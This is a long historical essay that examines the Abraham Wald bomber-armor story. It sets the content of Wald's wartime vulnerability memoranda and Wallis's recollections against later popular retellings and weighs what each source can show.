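# Abraham Wald and the bomber armor story: what is documented and what was added in retelling

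## The story as it is usually told, and the records behind it

Abraham Wald (1902–1950) was a mathematician and statistician who worked on military problems for the United States during the Second World War. Outside his field, people know him mainly from a story about bombers. In the usual story, it is 1943, and German defenses are shooting down too many American planes. Officers want to add armor, but it is so heavy that they can protect only part of each plane. On the bombers that return, they find most of the holes in the fuselage and very few around the engines, so they propose to armor the fuselage. Wald tells them to armor the engines, because the planes hit there are the ones that never came back. The officers take his advice, and crews survive. *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, tells roughly this version before examining it critically.

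The officers' mistake is called survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from cases that passed some filter while ignoring those that did not. Here the filter is whether a plane returned. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of mutual funds, where averaging the returns of today's funds leaves out those that did badly and closed.

This example of the bias uses invented numbers. Suppose a hundred bombers take one hit each, fifty in the engine and fifty in the fuselage. The engine hits bring down thirty planes and the fuselage hits bring down five. The engine's vulnerability, the probability that a hit there brings the plane down, is therefore 60 percent, and the fuselage's is 10 percent. But the ground crew can count holes only in the planes that return, and finds 20 in engines and 45 in fuselages, so the engine looks like the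 safer place to be hit.

But the holes alone don't prove this. If 31 hits had landed on engines and 69 on fuselages, and 35 percent of hits on either part had been fatal, the ground crew would have counted almost the same 20 and 45. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the hit distribution, which is the share of all hits that lands on each part, including hits on planes that were lost. Short versions of the story tend to skip this step.

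### Six claims

The story contains at least six claims, and evidence for one may not support another. People usually repeat the claims together, and believe or doubt them all.

1. Officers brought data on damage to returning planes.
2. They proposed to armor the parts with the most hits.
3. Wald told them to armor the parts without holes.
4. He plotted the hits on a drawing of a plane.
5. The military adopted the advice.
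6. The advice saved crews.

Not every version makes all six claims. Claim 4 appears mostly with the illustrations, especially the drawing of a plane seen from above and covered in red dots. Casselman found one website presenting its picture as Wald's own sketches. The last two claims make good headlines. Nye (2022), in *The mathematician who saved hundreds of flight crews during World War II*, credits Wald with changing how both the Navy and the Army's air arm thought about armor, and War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* puts claim 6 in its title.

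Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Wald could have worked from real damage data without any officer having proposed anything foolish. He could have worked out which parts were most vulnerable and left decisions about armor to others. If engineers put armor around an engine for reasons unrelated to Wald, claim 5 would still be false.

### Wald and the Statistical Research Group

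Wald came from Kolozsvár, a Hungarian city that became Cluj, in Romania, after the First World War. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, his relatives taught him at home because the schools required attendance on Saturdays and his Jewish family kept the Sabbath. He studied at the university in Cluj and then in Vienna, where he worked on geometry under the mathematician Karl Menger. MacTutor dates his doctorate to 1931, but Wald gave the year as 1930 in a 1941 biographical note transcribed in *Columbia. Promotions and Memorial Minute for Abraham Wald*. Jewish mathematicians had little hope of a university post in Vienna in those years, so Wald earned his living by tutoring a banker in mathematics and working for an institute that studied business cycles. This work drew him into economics and statistics.

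Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The Cowles Commission, an American organization for economic research, invited Wald to the United States, and he left that summer. By that autumn he was at Columbia University in New York, where the statistician Harold Hotelling had found him a fellowship. His former student Harold Freeman records in the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald* (2008, first published in 1968) that eight of Wald's nine close relatives in Europe died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. In December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Columbia's economics department sent the university a list of the foreigners on its staff. Next to Wald's name, the department noted that the registration officials "were in doubt how to describe nationality."

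He became a full professor in 1945. He and his wife died in a plane crash on December 13, 1950, during a lecture tour of India. Wald was 48 and had written no memoir, so any account of his conversations with officers about armor has to come from other people.

He worked during the war for the Statistical Research Group (SRG), a team at Columbia that the government funded through the Applied Mathematics Panel, part of its wartime research agency. Hotelling was the official investigator, and W. Allen Wallis, a young economist and statistician from Stanford, directed the research. O'Reilly's *The Statistical Research Group of World War II* puts the number of researchers at 18. They included the future Nobel laureates Milton Friedman and George Stigler. About thirty young women, most of them mathematics graduates of Hunter and Vassar colleges, did the computing.

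Sources give different dates for the start of the SRG. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, says spring 1942 and cites letters that Wallis exchanged that April with W. Edwards Deming of the Census Bureau. But those letters were about teaching, a separate project from the SRG. Wallis wanted a statistics curriculum suited to the war, and Deming suggested short courses in quality control for engineers. The telegram asking Wallis to come to New York and help run the group, which O'Reilly dates to that spring, is better evidence.

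Casselman says summer. So does the historical paper *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, which draws on the wartime reports of Warren Weaver, the official who set up the group. According to the paper, Weaver went to Hotelling in the summer of 1942, and Hotelling sent him to Wallis. The telegram can hardly have gone out before that, so either one of the seasons is slightly wrong or everything happened within a few weeks around June. Wallis was at Columbia by mid-1942, and the evidence doesn't let us date his arrival much more exactly.

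The group handled hundreds of problems, from the fuzes on artillery shells to the quality of rocket fuel. An early one was whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-caliber machine guns or four 20-millimeter cannon. The answer depended partly on how easily a hit would bring a plane down. Nobody knew, so the statisticians and experienced officers agreed on ranges that almost certainly contained the true values. The machine guns were better under four of the five assumptions about vulnerability, and the cannon were better under the fifth, by 20 percent. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* reports that Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive." The standard story leaves out that the SRG had a use for vulnerability figures unrelated to where to put armor.

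Wald's fame from the SRG years rests on sequential analysis rather than his bomber work. In this method of testing goods or weapons, the inspector checks results as they come in and stops once they are clear enough to decide. Wallis and Friedman had the idea and took it to Wald. He doubted that it would lead anywhere, but two days later he telephoned to say that such tests existed and were more powerful than the old ones.

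### How the papers survived

Wald wrote eight technical memoranda on estimating aircraft vulnerability from the damage to returning planes. Writers usually date them to 1943, which is consistent with their numbering. Footnotes in the 1980 reprint, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, identify the first four parts as SRG memos 85, 87, 88 and 89 and as Applied Mathematics Panel memos 76.1 to 76.4. The panel was created in late 1942, so it cannot have issued them before then.

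The papers went unpublished for more than thirty years. Phil DePoy, who directed the Operations Evaluation Group at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US Navy, told Casselman that Wallis walked into his office one day with a large box of loose papers. Wallis had gathered them when the SRG closed its office in 1946, and had found the box while moving out of his house in Rochester, New York. He asked whether any of the papers were worth saving. DePoy read everything, decided that most of it was not, and kept only a package of items by Wald. He published them as eight papers in July 1980, after "some minimal editing".

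DePoy must have been wrong in remembering that the visit came after Wallis had moved to Washington for a senior post at the State Department. The State Department's *W. Allen Wallis* dates that appointment to September 23, 1982, more than two years after the reprint. Wallis himself wrote in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in June 1980 that arrangements for publishing Wald's work had "now been made," though he did not yet know how or where it would appear. The box must have changed hands before that. DePoy's mistake about the date is an ordinary slip and casts no doubt on the box. The center's page for Wald (1980) gives its publication date as July 7, 1980, and its length as 100 pages.

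The memoranda could have survived without the box. In the memo he sent out with the Wald reprint, DePoy wrote that some copies of the originals had been available all along, and that analysts had applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. The papers DePoy did not keep may be the greater loss, and he left no list of them. If the box held a letter from an officer asking for the work, or a note on what became of it, that was the evidence most needed for claims 2 and 5.

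The reprint is dense algebra, with hardly a word about the war. Around 1981 DePoy asked Marc Mangel to prepare a version fit for publication, ahead of the Operations Evaluation Group's fortieth anniversary. Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published "Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability" in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1984. Their article explains Wald's method and his worked example of 400 planes, and it is still the usual guide to the memoranda.

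### What each kind of evidence can show

Only the memoranda date from the war and come from Wald himself. They can show what problem he worked on, what data he assumed he would have, and what he concluded, so they are the first place to check claims 1, 3 and 4. They are much weaker evidence of what people said aloud. A mathematical paper would not normally mention that a colonel had wanted armor on the fuselage, so the omission is little evidence either way.

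For the officers' side, we have recollections, chiefly Wallis's. In 1980 he published a memoir of the SRG and, in the same issue, a rejoinder, a short follow-up note that describes Wald's aircraft work. He had run the group, so he was in a position to know, but he was writing more than thirty-five years later. He joked in the memoir that the memory he had at 37 was "something that now I can scarcely recall ever having had." DePoy's account of the box has an error typical of such memories, in that it is probably right in substance but gets the order of events wrong. Claim 2 depends almost entirely on recollections like these.

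Confirming claim 5 would require records showing where the aircraft's armor was and when it changed, along with a document connecting the change to Wald. Confirming claim 6 would also require comparing losses among planes with and without the change on similar missions. Some documents may still be found. Wallis got a copy of the SRG's final report from the National Archives, which also held other papers of the group, and researchers can use the memo numbers in the reprint to request specific memos.

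University files and obituaries are good sources for Wald's dates and posts, but they contain almost nothing useful about the bombers. *Columbia. Promotions and Memorial Minute for Abraham Wald* includes the economists' April 1945 case for promoting him, which praises his war work on quality control. It also includes the faculty's 1951 memorial minute, which lists his achievements from decision theory to geometry but doesn't mention aircraft. Freeman's entry doesn't mention aircraft either. These omissions don't mean much, because the memoranda were unpublished military work, and colleagues who had never seen them could not have praised them.

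Popular books, articles and pictures far outnumber the other sources. None of them is evidence of what happened in 1943 unless its author names an earlier source. But their dates show when each detail entered the story, and a detail that first appears sixty years after the event needs a good explanation for its absence from earlier sources.

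## What Wald's wartime memoranda say

The first four of the eight memoranda treat the plane as a whole. In Part I, Wald works out how likely a plane is to survive a single hit anywhere on it. He needs that figure before he can compare parts such as the engine and the wings.

### The chance of surviving one hit

Wald supposes that an analyst knows only how many planes took part in a mission and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. His main symbols are these:

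- N is the number of planes that took part.
- a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are the planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, each as a fraction of N.
- q is the probability that a plane survives a hit, so 1 − q is the probability that the hit brings it down.

He then shows that q must satisfy this equation:

a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

The shorter of his two derivations starts from an imaginary mission in which the enemy fires dummy bullets that leave a mark but do no harm. Every plane comes home, and the ground crew can count every hit. With live ammunition, a plane that survives each hit with probability q survives two hits with probability q². So if a fraction a₂ of the planes came back from the real mission with two hits, a fraction a₂/q² would have come back with two marks from dummy bullets. In the same way, the fraction with one mark would be a₁/q, the fraction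 with three would be a₃/q³, and so on. Together these fractions include every plane that was hit, so they add up to 1 − a₀, where a₀ is the fraction that came back untouched. The analyst knows all the a's and can solve for q, because only one value between 0 and 1 fits.

In Wald's first example, 400 planes fly and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The equation becomes

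0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and q comes out at 0.851, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down. From there he estimates when the missing planes fell. About 12 of the 20 went down at the first hit and about 5 at the second.

In Wald's second example, a fifth of the planes fail to return, compared with a twentieth in the first, yet q is 0.87, almost the same. The planes in the second example came under more fire, but each hit was no more dangerous, so a high loss rate doesn't prove that a plane is fragile.

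The calculation depends on four assumptions. The first is that the enemy shot down every missing plane, so a bomber that ran out of fuel over the sea would wrongly count as shot down. Casselman lists this as Wald's first simplification. The second is that a hit is no more dangerous to a damaged plane than to an intact one. The third is that the mission involves so many planes that chance can be ignored. The fourth is that no missing plane took more hits than the worst-hit survivor, which took five in the first example.

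Wald relaxes two of these assumptions in later parts. In Parts II to IV he allows for hits that weaken the plane, so he can calculate only a range, not an exact answer. In one example he supposes that each hit reduces the chance of surviving the next to between 80 and 90 percent of what it was. The chance of surviving the first hit then lies between 0.844 and 0.974, and the chance of surviving five lies between 0.094 and 0.149. Fe sees this as an early case of partial identification, a method in economics that reports a range when the data do not determine a single number.

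Part VI deals with chance variation in the data. For a mission in which 475 of 500 planes return, Wald finds 95 percent confidence limits of 0.801 and 0.912 for q, the probability that a plane survives a hit. So even with data from 500 flights, the chance that a hit brings a plane down could be anything from about 9 to 20 percent. He gives no such limits for separate parts of the plane, where the uncertainty would be larger because there would be fewer hits on each part.

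### Engines, fuselage and fuel system

Part V is where Wald divides the plane into parts, and Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, picks it out as the memorandum closest to the legend. Its example also has 400 planes, but they have a worse day than the ones in Part I. Only 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The equation is

0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

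and q is 0.85. The returning planes have 68 + 58 + 36 + 40 = 202 holes between them.

Next, Wald gives each part an area, measured as the enemy gunner would see it. The two engines cover 35 square feet, the fuselage 45, the fuel system 20 and everything else 30. He assumes that hits land in proportion to area, so the engines, with 35 of the 130 square feet, take 26.9 percent of all hits. He writes this share as γ(i), where i stands for the part. These shares together are the hit distribution. The part's share of the holes in returning planes is δ(i). The probability of surviving a hit on part i is then

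q(i) = δ(i) × q / γ(i)

If hits on every part were equally dangerous, each part's share of the holes in returning planes would equal its share of all hits. The engines would then have about 54 of the 202 holes. They have 39, or 19.3 percent, because some of the planes hit in the engines did not return. The formula gives 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61 as the chance of surviving an engine hit, which makes the engines' vulnerability 0.39. Wald's figures for all four parts are as follows.

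| Part | Share of area, γ(i) | Holes in returning planes | Share of holes, δ(i) | Vulnerability, 1 − q(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 0.269 | 39 | 0.193 | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 0.346 | 78 | 0.386 | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 0.154 | 31 | 0.154 | 0.15 |
| Other parts | 0.231 | 54 | 0.267 | 0.02 |

The engines have more holes than the fuel system and are more than twice as vulnerable to a hit. Armoring the part with the fewest holes, which is the popular correction to the officers' plan in the standard story, would therefore be a mistake. It would protect the fuel system, which has 31 holes and where a hit is exactly as dangerous as the average hit. The officers' own choice, the fuselage, is also poor because only one hit in twenty there is fatal, though it has the most holes.

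The fuel system has few holes because it is small. Adjusted for area, the engines have 1.1 holes per square foot, the fuel system about 1.6, the fuselage 1.7 and the other parts 1.8, which is the same order that Wald's method gives. Every part of the plane has holes, so the rule "armor the places without holes" would not identify any part to armor here.

### Rarely hit, or fatal when hit

Counting holes per square foot works only if hits land in proportion to area. Wald writes that the damage to returning planes is not enough to determine both where the hits landed and how dangerous they were, and he proves it with an extreme case. If a plane has two parts and all the holes in the returning planes are in one of them, the enemy may never have hit the other part, or every hit there may have been fatal.

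The vulnerability estimates in Part V depend heavily on how hits are distributed among the parts of the plane. If the engines had taken only 19.3 percent of all hits, perhaps because the gunners aimed at the fuselage, their 39 holes would be the number expected for a part of average vulnerability. The engines' estimated vulnerability would drop from 0.39 to 0.15, even though the returning planes had the same holes.

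So the hit distribution has to come from somewhere else. Wald suggests working it out from how widely the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land. For his example he uses exposed area, which is the easiest to measure. In a rejoinder that Liu quotes, Wallis says Wald assumed an even spread of hits "on good evidence." Wald may well have had such evidence, but the memoranda contain none, and in them he assumes an even spread for convenience in working an example.

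In Part VII, Wald acknowledges that the hit distribution may be hard to get, because the area a gunner sees changes as the planes turn. He shows that an analyst without it can still calculate an upper limit on one part's vulnerability by assuming that hits to that part caused every loss.

Wald's method can be applied to the hundred bombers from the opening example, each of which took one hit. Twenty returned with a hole in the engine, 45 returned with a hole in the fuselage and 35 were lost. If engine hits caused all the losses, 55 planes took engine hits and 35 of them went down, so the chance that an engine hit downs a plane is at most 64 percent. The same reasoning gives at most 44 percent for the fuselage. These limits are correct but aren't enough to determine which part to protect.

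### A cannon shell in the engine

In Part VIII, Wald also separates hits by the type of enemy weapon. A thousand planes set out, 634 of them attack the target, and 32 of those are lost. The 602 survivors have 399 holes: 294 from flak (anti-aircraft shells fired from the ground), 50 from 20-millimeter aircraft cannon and 55 from 7.9-millimeter machine guns.

The analyst also doesn't know how much of the fire came from each weapon. Wald gets around this by considering only where each weapon's hits tend to land. He assumes that flak comes from in front and below, at 45 degrees, and fighter fire from straight ahead, and he uses each part's area as seen from those angles. He also has to assume that the part of the plane least vulnerable to each is about equally safe against all three weapons. He thinks the resulting error is "perhaps not serious."

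The most dangerous hit is a cannon shell in the engine area, which brings the plane down with probability 0.534. A machine-gun bullet in the cockpit area is second, at 0.194. When Wald ignores the type of weapon, the engine area is again the most vulnerable, at 0.179, ahead of the forward fuselage at 0.114. Choosing the area with the fewest holes as the most vulnerable would be a mistake here too, because that is the forward fuselage, with 32 holes to the engine area's 45.

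Wald calls all these data hypothetical, so the results should not be taken as facts about real bombers. The figure of 0.534 is based on seven holes, and three more cannon holes in engines would have lowered it to about a third. In the same table, a machine-gun bullet is more than twice as dangerous to the cockpit as a cannon shell, which is hard to believe of a real plane. Outlook India nevertheless reports the cannon shell and the cockpit as things Wald "specifically calculated," and adds that the Royal Air Force armored its planes accordingly.

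After these results, Wald writes that the vulnerability figures "can be used as guides for locating protective armor," the only remark in the examples about where armor should go. He adds that they can also help predict the losses on a future mission. Casselman writes that Wald "says nothing about what the military should do to improve things," which is slightly too strong. Casselman also counts only one memorandum on the vulnerability of different parts of the aircraft, which must be Part V, so he may have missed the remark in Part VIII.

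Still, Casselman is close to right, because the remark gives a use for the figures but leaves the decision to someone else. Anyone placing armor would also need to know its weight, whether it could stop a 20-millimeter shell, and how often each part gets hit. In the Part V example, the fuel system is three times as vulnerable as the fuselage but less than half the size, so completely protecting it would prevent only slightly more losses than completely protecting the fuselage. Protecting the engines would prevent far more losses than either. The memoranda contain no calculation of this kind.

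The remark may not be Wald's own. It appears in the commentary on a numerical example, and the examples are not separately signed, so a colleague at the SRG could have worked them out to make the algebra easier to use. They were probably not added in 1980, because the example in Part I uses a method from the instructions for Marchant machines, desk calculators of the kind the group's computing staff would have used. The remark is good evidence that someone in the group saw armor as a use for this work, and slightly weaker evidence that Wald did.

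### What is missing

The memoranda contain no real combat data. Part V and Part VIII both describe their numbers as hypothetical, and Part I begins by supposing what an analyst might know. The table in Part VIII, which sorts hits by weapon and by part of the aircraft, looks like a form that someone might have filled in on an airfield. Wald may have seen such records or may have been describing the records he wanted. Neither would show that officers brought him data and asked about armor.

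Wald doesn't name an aircraft type either. The plane in Part V has two engines and the one in Part VIII has a pilot and a co-pilot, but these details do little to identify the type. As Liu notes, nobody knows which planes Wald studied.

Wald's memoranda contain no picture of a plane. War History Online's caption for the red-dot drawing correctly calls his work a "not-illustrated report." Wald may have sketched planes on scrap paper while working out how to divide one into parts, but the memoranda do not support the claim that he plotted hits on a drawing.

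In two examples with invented numbers, Wald finds that the engines are the most vulnerable part of the plane. His method could have picked a different part if the numbers had been different. He does not tell anyone to put armor on the engines, and the memoranda mention no officer and no plan to armor the fuselage.

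## What colleagues remembered, and whether any aircraft was changed

Any evidence that officers proposed to armor the wrong parts has to come from someone other than Wald. Casselman looked for it in 2016, for a column published by the American Mathematical Society. He searched Wallis's 1980 memoir of the SRG, which he calls "practically the only source" on how the group operated, and found two short passages about aircraft damage, neither of which names Wald. In one, Wallis writes that the problem of aircraft vulnerability led the group to devise a way to estimate it from damage to returning planes. In the other, Wallis lists some of the group's reports, including his own note, "Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures."

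Casselman concluded that only these passages and the memoranda were factual, and that the rest of the story was fiction or, at best, "plausible reconstruction." He also inferred from the memoir that the SRG answered the questions it received and hardly ever advised the services on what to do with the answers. If so, it would have been unusual for the group to tell officers where to put their armor.

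But the group did give practical advice at least once. Liu quotes Wallis as saying that during the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944, senior Army officers flew to Washington for a day to discuss fuze settings for artillery shells, then flew back to apply advice from Milton Friedman and others. Wald could have advised officers about armor in the same way, but Casselman found nothing about it in the memoir.

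### Wallis's rejoinder

Casselman had missed Wallis's rejoinder, which runs to slightly more than a page and follows two brief comments the journal printed after the memoir. Stephen Stigler, a statistician at the University of Chicago and the son of George Stigler, pointed out the omission to him. Casselman then added a postscript calling his indignation at the internet's treatment of Wald "overblown."

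Conversable Economist quotes the relevant passage from Wallis at length. Wallis writes that while reviewing the SRG's history, he remembered some clever work by Wald that was still unpublished. After explaining what vulnerability means, he writes that the military "was inclined to provide protection for those parts" that showed the most hits on returning planes. Claim 2 depends on this sentence. Wallis then outlines Wald's method, which he says started from an even spread of hits.

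Wallis was as well placed as anyone to know this. He had directed the group, had just gone back over its history, and had a copy of its final report. He can't have taken the sentence about the military from Wald's memoranda, which contain nothing of the kind. He also doesn't seem to have consulted them as he wrote, because his examples of parts are the engine, aileron, pilot, stabilizer and elevator, while Wald's main example divides the plane into engines, fuselage, fuel system and everything else. Wallis must have either remembered the military's inclination or read about it in some other paper.

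But Wallis was writing some 37 years later, and he names no officer, meeting, branch of the military or type of aircraft. "Inclined" is also vague, and could describe a general's written proposal or a few remarks by engineers who had seen a table of bullet holes. Nor does Wallis write that Wald told anyone they were wrong. He mentions the military's inclination and then describes Wald's method, so readers can easily imagine a conversation between the two. The rejoinder makes it likely that some people in the services were thinking along these lines, but it isn't evidence that Wald confronted them.

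### Stephen Stigler's letter

Stephen Stigler had told the story himself in a May 1989 letter to *Nature* that also applied the idea of survivorship bias to the fossils of trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. Sketchplanations' cartoon page *Survivorship bias* reproduces the passage about planes. Stigler writes that the US military "were considering adding heavy armour" to the parts with the most hits, "until statisticians pointed out the fallacy."

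Stigler's account is already closer to the standard story than the rejoinder is. The inclination Wallis reported has become a plan under consideration, and someone now corrects the military. It is further from the standard story in that the planes are fighters and the statisticians are unnamed. Stigler also gives the simplified rule that the most vulnerable parts were those with the fewest hits, which fails in Wald's own example. He ends, apparently as a joke, by saying that the most vulnerable part of all, the pilot's head, had no serious scars in the planes that returned.

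Stigler's letter isn't independent of Wallis's rejoinder. Casselman reports that the letter called attention to Wallis's remarks, so Stigler had read them. He was a small child during the war and witnessed none of these events.

However, he also told Casselman that Wallis and his own father, George Stigler, had both mentioned Wald's aircraft work in conversation several times. George Stigler belonged to the SRG, so he could count as a second witness. But he and Wallis had known each other since graduate school and had decades in which to tell each other the same stories. The recollection also doesn't include anything either man said about what officers had wanted to do. The evidence for the officers' plan therefore depends on Wallis, with some possible secondhand support from George Stigler.

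### Who proposed the wrong armor

Wallis blamed only "the military," so later writers have had to choose whom to blame. In Now I Know's *Seeing is Disbelieving*, "Wald's superiors" suggest armoring the damaged areas. At the SRG, these would have been the statisticians Hotelling and Wallis. In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in late 1999, Perdita Stevens of the University of Edinburgh told a story she called "probably apocryphal," in which an unnamed air force counted the holes in its own fighters until "somebody noticed the flaw."

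Some versions blame a research organization. eduk8.me's *Beware of survivorship bias when interpreting data*, citing Matthew Syed's book *Black Box Thinking* (2015), says researchers at the "Center for Naval Analysis" worked on the problem during the war. No organization had that name at the time. According to the center's own history, *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), the physicist Philip Morse set up its earliest forerunner in 1942 to help the Navy hunt German submarines. That group changed its name in 1944 and again in 1945, and became the Center for Naval Analyses in 1962, when it merged with three others. The American heavy bombers that flew over Germany belonged to the Army's air arm, not the Navy.

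The most likely cause of the mistake is the 1980 reprint, which has the center's name on its cover. Someone who looked up Wald's work could easily have mistaken its publisher for his wartime client, although nobody has shown that this happened. Columbia University may have added to the confusion, because it sponsored the Navy's group from 1942 to 1945, while the SRG was also working there. No evidence supports the versions that blame the Navy's group, but they aren't absurd, because by the end of the war the group had a division concerned with protecting airmen.

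Boroughs also says Wallis probably took his box of papers to the center because the University of Rochester, where Wallis worked for many years, was the center's academic sponsor from 1967 to 1983.

In a British version of the story, Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the British forces, spots the error. The Royal Air Force's Bomber Command surveys its returning planes and recommends armor where the damage is heaviest. Blackett's Operational Research Section replies that the armor should go on the untouched areas. *examine your assumptions*, a LessWrong post, doubts this version because of the attitudes of Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command. The post also reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in Bomber Command's research section during the war, mentions no such incident in his later account. A commenter adds that Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which ran the navy,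 and that he and Harris had clashed repeatedly.

Dyson's account doesn't disprove the story, because he could have left the episode out or never heard of it. But nobody in the discussion produced a wartime document or a witness for it. Wald's version has some support from the memoranda and Wallis.

### Whether anyone moved the armor

The best-known claim that the military took Wald's advice comes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who writes in *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014) that Wald's recommendations "were quickly put into effect" and that the navy and the air force kept using them through the Korean and Vietnam wars. Others had made the claim before him. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008) says that bombers with the new armor came home more often, with dents in the armor. Outlook India says that the Royal Air Force took the advice and that the force's losses fell. The aviation press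 repeats the claim, and Michelsen, in *Making Aircraft Survivable*, credits Wald with helping to save "untold numbers of aircrews."

The part about Korea and Vietnam probably goes back to DePoy's memo with the Wald reprint, in which he wrote only of the "analysis of data" from both wars. This is a much smaller claim, because analysts can use a formula to study damage without anyone changing a plane, and DePoy doesn't mention armor. The word "recommendations" is also too strong, since the memoranda contain only a remark that the figures could guide the placing of armor. There seems to be no earlier evidence for "quickly."

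In Korea, Boroughs writes, Douglas Brooks and Origen Bingham studied which position in an attack formation was the most dangerous. Many pilots thought it was the last, but the data showed the opposite, and the Navy changed its tactics. In Vietnam, the Navy's analysts helped pilots outmaneuver Soviet-made missiles, and over three years the hit rate fell from one in 15 missiles to one in 48. Boroughs mentions neither Wald nor armor in his chapters on the two wars. His book is short and must leave out a great deal, but it has many cases in which analysis changed what the Navy did, and the center that published Wald's memoranda had good reason to include another.

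The aviation writer Bill Sweetman (2024), in *Everything you’ve been told about the ‘Chickenpox bomber’ is wrong, here’s why*, objects that nobody explains how or where the military put Wald's advice into effect. Factories built wartime bombers in blocks, or batches made to the same specification. Sweetman points out that no one has named a block of B-17Gs or B-24Js, the main late-war versions of the American heavy bombers, with the changes. He has written a book about the A-10, a heavily armored attack plane, and has attended conferences on protecting aircraft, yet he first came across the story only a few years before writing about it.

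This is his best objection, but it doesn't settle the matter, because workshops could have bolted plates onto finished planes without the change appearing in the factory's list of blocks. Even then, there should be instructions to the workshops, and anyone who credits Wald with the change ought to be able to cite some.

Sweetman also argues that Wald was too late. By the time he reported his work, the last versions of both bombers were already flying with self-sealing fuel tanks and armor in selected places, and they kept essentially the same protection until the end of the war. German documents reproduced by Liu support part of this. A Luftwaffe handbook dated September 1942 marks six protected fuel tanks on the B-17. The Applied Mathematics Panel did not exist yet, so its memos cannot have led to that protection. A German training poster from 1943 gives the thickness of the B-24's armor,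 which was around the cockpit and gun turrets, where the crew sat.

These documents can't show whether anything changed in 1944 or 1945, and Sweetman's chronology is imprecise. He dates the last versions to after the heavy losses over Schweinfurt and Berlin, but American heavy bombers did not attack Berlin until March 1944, well after the date usually given for Wald's memoranda. Factories kept building both types into 1945, so there was still time to change them.

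He also doubts that the military could have been so wrong about armor. Fighter pilots knew to aim for the engines and the cockpit, he writes, so the people who designed bombers must have known that those parts were vulnerable. The German poster likewise names the wing between the inner engines as the B-24's most sensitive part. But someone can misread a table of bullet holes even if an engineer elsewhere knows better. And if fighters did aim at engines, hits were not spread evenly. Wald's example would then understate the danger of an engine hit, because the engines would have taken more than the 26.9 percent of hits expected from an even spread.

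Sweetman thinks the services had mostly forgotten the lessons of the Second World War by the time of the Korean War. Jets were so sensitive to weight that designers left out armor and self-sealing tanks. From the late 1950s, designers also assumed that any hit would come from a missile and be fatal, which turned out to be wrong in Vietnam.

Missing holes do seem to have led to a change in one later aircraft, the F-4 Phantom. *examine your assumptions* takes this case from Robert Ball's textbook on aircraft survivability. Phantoms that survived combat had no holes in the narrowest part of the tail. The hydraulic lines that worked the elevators and rudder ran close together there, so a single hit could cut them all. Engineers spread the lines out rather than adding armor. A commenter on the post says that Ball's book never mentions Wald, Wallis or the SRG. So engineers could improve a plane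 using the reasoning in the standard story without any visible influence from Wald.

It is also telling that Wallis wrote in his rejoinder only that Wald had devised methods. If the services had moved armor on Wald's advice and saved crews, the rejoinder was the natural place to say so. It would have been an even better story than the one about the fuzes, for which Wallis gave a month, a battle and a named adviser.

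### The pages snatched from Wald

Wallis knew that stories about the group tended to grow, and in 1980 he tried to correct a couple of them. One was about Hotelling's first trip to Dahlgren, where the Navy tested its guns. In the story, one person told Hotelling that the car would leave at 8:00 and another told him 8:30, so he turned up at 8:15 and missed it. This led to jokes about statisticians drowning in streams that were three feet deep on average. Wallis explained that Hotelling had set out early enough to arrive by 7:45 but was held up by an extraordinary delay.

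Wallis did not expect to put an end to the story he was correcting, or to the legend that Wald's own work was "snatched away from him because he lacked a security clearance." Liu attributes these remarks to the memoir, but in them Wallis distinguishes "this note" from "my paper," so they probably come from the rejoinder. If so, he wrote about the military's inclination within about a page of correcting tall stories, which makes it a little less likely that he was repeating one.

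The legend about Wald's security clearance is partly true. Hotelling wrote in 1951 that Wald had officially been an enemy alien and could not see secret material. Someone made the "facetious suggestion" that colleagues should snatch away each page as he wrote it and never show it to him again. A federal court solved the problem by hearing Wald's case early and making him a citizen. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, still treats the page-snatching as a joke but attributes the joke to Wald's secretaries. In the version that annoyed Wallis, the pages really were snatched away.

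The joke can be separated from the legend because Hotelling wrote the joke down soon after Wald's death. The earliest known written account of the armor story dates from 1980.

### Where more evidence might be

The most promising document is Wallis's note, "Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures." It should show whether Wallis, the SRG's director, was thinking of armor or of other uses, such as choosing guns for fighters. Casselman asked whether reports like this still exist "in some deep archive." Some probably do, because in 1980 the National Archives held the SRG's final report and other papers in its Center for Polar and Scientific Archives.

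The Applied Mathematics Panel's files may be even more useful. The panel filed Wald's first four memos under one number, which suggests it treated them as one study. If it kept a file on that study, the file might contain the original request, with the name of the office that sent it and perhaps that office's plans. A researcher would need the wartime modification orders for the B-17 and B-24 to find out whether anyone acted on the work. An order that moved armor and cited one of these memos would be the first direct evidence that Wald's work changed an aircraft.

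## How books, articles and a drawing added to the story

Stephen Stigler wrote about the bullet holes in a letter to *Nature* in May 1989, and the statistician Howard Wainer put them in the title of an academic paper the same year. *Eelworms, Bullet Holes, and Geraldine Ferraro* (Wainer, 1989) discusses the problems that arise when nobody knows how a sample was selected. Its main example is the SAT, an American college entrance test. Only students who choose to take the test have scores, so their average can be a poor guide to students in general, just as returning bombers are to bombers in general.

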